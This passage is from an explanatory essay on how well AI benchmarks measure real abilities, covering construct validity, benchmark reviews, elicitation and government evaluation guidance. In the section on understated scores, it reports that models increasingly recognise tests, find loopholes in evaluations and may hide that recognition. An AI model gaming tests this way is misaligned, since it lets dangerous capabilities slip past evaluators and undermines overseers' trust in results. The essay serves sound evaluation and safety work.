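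Claims about jobs depend heavily on construct validity, which no single result can establish. Researchers can ask experts whether the tasks cover the whole ability (content validity). They can also check whether scores correlate with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), correlate much less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity), and predict results outside the test (predictive validity). The comparison of ImageNet accuracy with results on practical image tasks tested predictive validity, and among the stronger networks, ImageNet accuracy mostly did not predict those results.

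*Measuring what Matters*, by Bean and colleagues, reviews 445 benchmark papers to examine how often benchmark designers take this kind of care. A keyword search of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences found 2,189 papers, which a language model narrowed to 522. A team of 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" usually are. About 12% of the benchmarks used only tasks that were easy to obtain, and another 27% partly relied on them. About 21% required a particular output format, so a model could fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or margins of error to compare results.

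These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, equivalent to agreeing about 76% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, including some of the most influential.

Bean's team makes eight recommendations to designers:

- Define the ability precisely.
- Measure that ability and nothing else.
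- Choose tasks that represent it.
- Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
- Prepare for contamination.
- Use statistics to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Explain why the test is valid.

They apply the list to GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but say its designers should have kept some questions secret and analysed models' errors. They are more cautious about treating a score on it as a measure of logical reasoning. The same benchmark can be valid for one claim and not for another.

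### Estimating abilities from scores

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, who also worked on the review, estimates abilities from the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as counting objects and detecting sarcasm. It uses factor analysis, a statistical technique, to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together.

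A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variation. But larger models tended to score higher on this factor, so it may have reflected size more than any particular ability. Kearns built a statistical model that treats size as a cause of the abilities and connects abilities to scores through an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor then split into several, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. One was strongest on simple counting and parsing, and another on keeping track of many steps.

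Kearns argues that including model size showed the single general factor to be an illusion. But a version with the S-shaped curve and without size produced nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve is the more likely reason the single factor disappeared. Whether models seem to have one general ability or several can thus depend on how the researcher converts scores into abilities. Kearns's model predicted scores on left-out tasks slightly better than an earlier method, but chance could explain the difference. Because all 19 tasks are multiple-choice, the results can't show which of these abilities matter at work.

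*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) proposes that researchers start with a theory. A *nomological network* describes how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. For instance, one psychological theory divides reasoning into tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving logical syllogisms. Researchers also expect reasoning to correlate with working memory and to be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

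Under this proposal, researchers would first build a test for each task and check whether it is valid. They would then combine the results into a reasoning score and see whether many models' scores fit the expected pattern. If they don't, the tests or the theory must be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first.

The theory describes people, and language models may need a different one. Freiesleben accepts this but thinks the human theory is a good starting point because readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense.

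Larger models do better at nearly everything, so even the two least related tasks in Kearns's data were positively correlated. A good reasoning test could therefore fail the check because its scores correlate with scores for emotional intelligence, unless researchers compared models of similar size.

### Can a benchmark measure general ability?

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no benchmark can support a claim of general ability. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms cover arbitrary categories, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

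Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks are similarly arbitrary. The designers of GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", had no theory of which tasks make up language understanding. They collected 30 suggestions from colleagues and chose among them largely on practical grounds, such as licences and file formats. ImageNet was supposed to cover the world of objects, but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China.

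An average over many tasks also combines percentages that mean different things. In an example Raji's team borrows from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose them. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for well-defined jobs such as transcribing speech, and would study broader abilities with other methods, such as analysing errors and designing tests to expose particular weaknesses.

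But a few tests could predict results on many others if scores rise and fall together, just as a poll can be informative without including every voter. Scores do tend to move together. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and earlier studies of other benchmarks found similar correlations. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern.

This reply works best for models that are far apart. When Kearns adjusted for size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. The correlation should also be weaker among the leading models, because they differ less. If it is 0.64 among models of all kinds, it would typically be about 0.27 in a group that varies only a third as much on one of the tasks. This may partly explain why two models with almost the same Epoch index could differ by 17 points on Epoch's own work.

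The tests are also a biased sample of tasks, so correlations among multiple-choice tests can't show that models with high scores will be good at arranging music. Correlations also can't show how often a model will succeed. Claude Fable 5 was a leading model on both SWE-bench Pro and freelance projects, but its success rate was about five times as high on SWE-bench Pro.

Correlated benchmark scores justify saying that one model is broadly more capable than a much weaker one. But Raji and colleagues are right that the scores don't show what share of all tasks or of any particular job the better model can do.

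### Checking an announcement of 80%

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 80% on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks, up from 65% for its previous model. The table shows what further checks might find. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, and all the numbers are invented.

| Check | New model (%) | Previous model (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the scores as announced | 80 | 65 | 15 |
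| Give both models the same scaffold and budget | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| Remove 50 faulty tasks | 87 | 80 | 7 |
| Block access to published fixes | 77 | 72 | 5 |
| Count only patches that maintainers accept | 46 | 36 | 10 |

The developer had tested its previous model a year earlier, with a weaker scaffold and fewer tokens. Rerunning that model in the new setup removes more than half of the announced gain. A buyer should also ask how many attempts each model had. If a task counts as solved when any of five attempts passes, a model with a 27.5% chance of passing each attempt will score 80%, assuming the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent.

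An audit then finds 50 tasks whose tests reject correct patches, a fault auditors also found in SWE-bench. Removing these tasks raises both scores. Next, the developer blocks access to the published fixes, and both scores fall, but the new model's falls further.

So far, only a program has checked the patches. An AI judge could assess code quality more cheaply than people, but it might be too lenient, like the one that greatly overstated newer models' success on freelance projects. So the developer asks the projects' maintainers to review a random sample of the patches that passed, mixed with human-written ones. They accept 60% of the new model's patches and 50% of the previous model's. Applied to all the patches that passed, these rates give the 46% and 36% in the last row. If the maintainers also reject a quarter of the human patches, some of the AI patches they rejected are probably usable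 too.

The announced 80% was a poor guide to how many patches maintainers would accept. But the improvement was real, and larger than the cleaned-up test scores suggested. A reader who stopped at the fourth row would see a gain of only 5 points and might conclude that progress was slowing.

Even the last row doesn't show what share of a programmer's job the model can do, because someone else had already found and described each problem. It does help with estimating the model's value. If an attempt costs $10, checking it costs $25 and a programmer charges $100 to fix the problem, then trying the new model first costs an average of

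$35 + 0.54 × $100 = $89,

a saving of 11%. With the previous model, the average is $99 and the saving is 1%. The 10-point gain in acceptance turns a tool that was hardly worth using into a moderately useful one.

Applying a discount from an earlier study is quicker than the maintainers' review, but it can't establish a new model's real success rate. In METR's study, maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, which would reduce an announced score of 80% to 32%. But the newest model in that study came out in September 2025, and such discounts can quickly grow or shrink. In Cursor's tests, blocking leaked answers hardly affected Claude Opus 4.6's score but lowered Claude Opus 4.8's by 14 points. On freelance projects, the best success rate rose about tenfold in nine months. An old discount is still a good reason to check a new model for the same fault.

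### When a score is too low

Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI tripled a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. *Elicitation* is evaluators' term for searching for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's ability.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, describes other causes of low scores. A model may refuse questions because of its safeguards, or misunderstand the required format. The company hosting it may run a compressed version or allow it less context. The guidance suggests comparing early results with published scores to detect these problems.

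A score that understates a model's ability is most dangerous when it decides whether the model needs safeguards. Suppose a developer adds protections against misuse if a model can complete 60% of a set of cyberattack tasks. The model can complete 65%, but the grading for a tenth of the tasks rejects every correct solution. The model scores 58.5%, and the developer releases it without the protections. A buyer who relied on an equally understated score for office work would lose only some productivity. An overstated score also causes problems in safety testing, because unnecessary safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, but a missed danger may be much harder to undo.

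Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The International AI Safety Report (2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. NAAIMES adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading its output won't always reveal the problem.

Elicitation can also go too far. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until the score stops rising may have fitted them to the test questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends choosing the settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another, typically 20% to 30% of the total. Reporting on fewer questions makes the score less precise. On a 500-question benchmark, a quarter is 125 questions, and chance could move a score of 80% by about 7 points in either direction, compared with 3.5 points for the full set.

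UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree that evaluators should test either a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, depending on their purpose. A regulator worried about misuse needs to know the model's best performance, because a determined attacker will look for settings that improve performance. A company choosing an office assistant should test it with the tools and budget its staff will have.

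### What official guidance asks for

The International AI Safety Report, with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that pre-release tests don't reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk. It finds that these tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. The report uses only evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the later steep rise in success on freelance projects. It therefore supports a general warning about test scores better than a specific estimate of how much they overstate usefulness.

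In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published a draft called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. One of these practices is to qualify any claim based on the results.

The draft concentrates on what models can do, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks for more attention to reliability. Two agents may both succeed 70% of the time. If one always fails on the same tasks, a company can give those tasks to people, but if the other fails unpredictably, somebody has to check all of its work. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while their combined measure of reliability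 improved only slightly. They call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They say an agent with 90% accuracy might be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

Under the NAAIMES guidance, which followed in July, evaluators should define what they are measuring, score every model by the same criteria, report uncertainty and read transcripts for signs of cheating. They should also check automatic graders against human judgement on a representative sample of answers. Repeating that check for new models should reveal graders that have become too lenient.

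This guidance covers the accuracy of a score much better than its practical meaning. It doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of agents, expert assessments and trials of people using AI, which provide most of the evidence for claims about jobs and value. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of work.

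NIST has since started two projects that address other weaknesses of public benchmarks. One tests models on data that developers haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the other, an August draft that sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design tests around their own needs. A law firm could use such a method to test a model on the kinds of contracts the firm handles, and have its lawyers decide which drafts they would accept.
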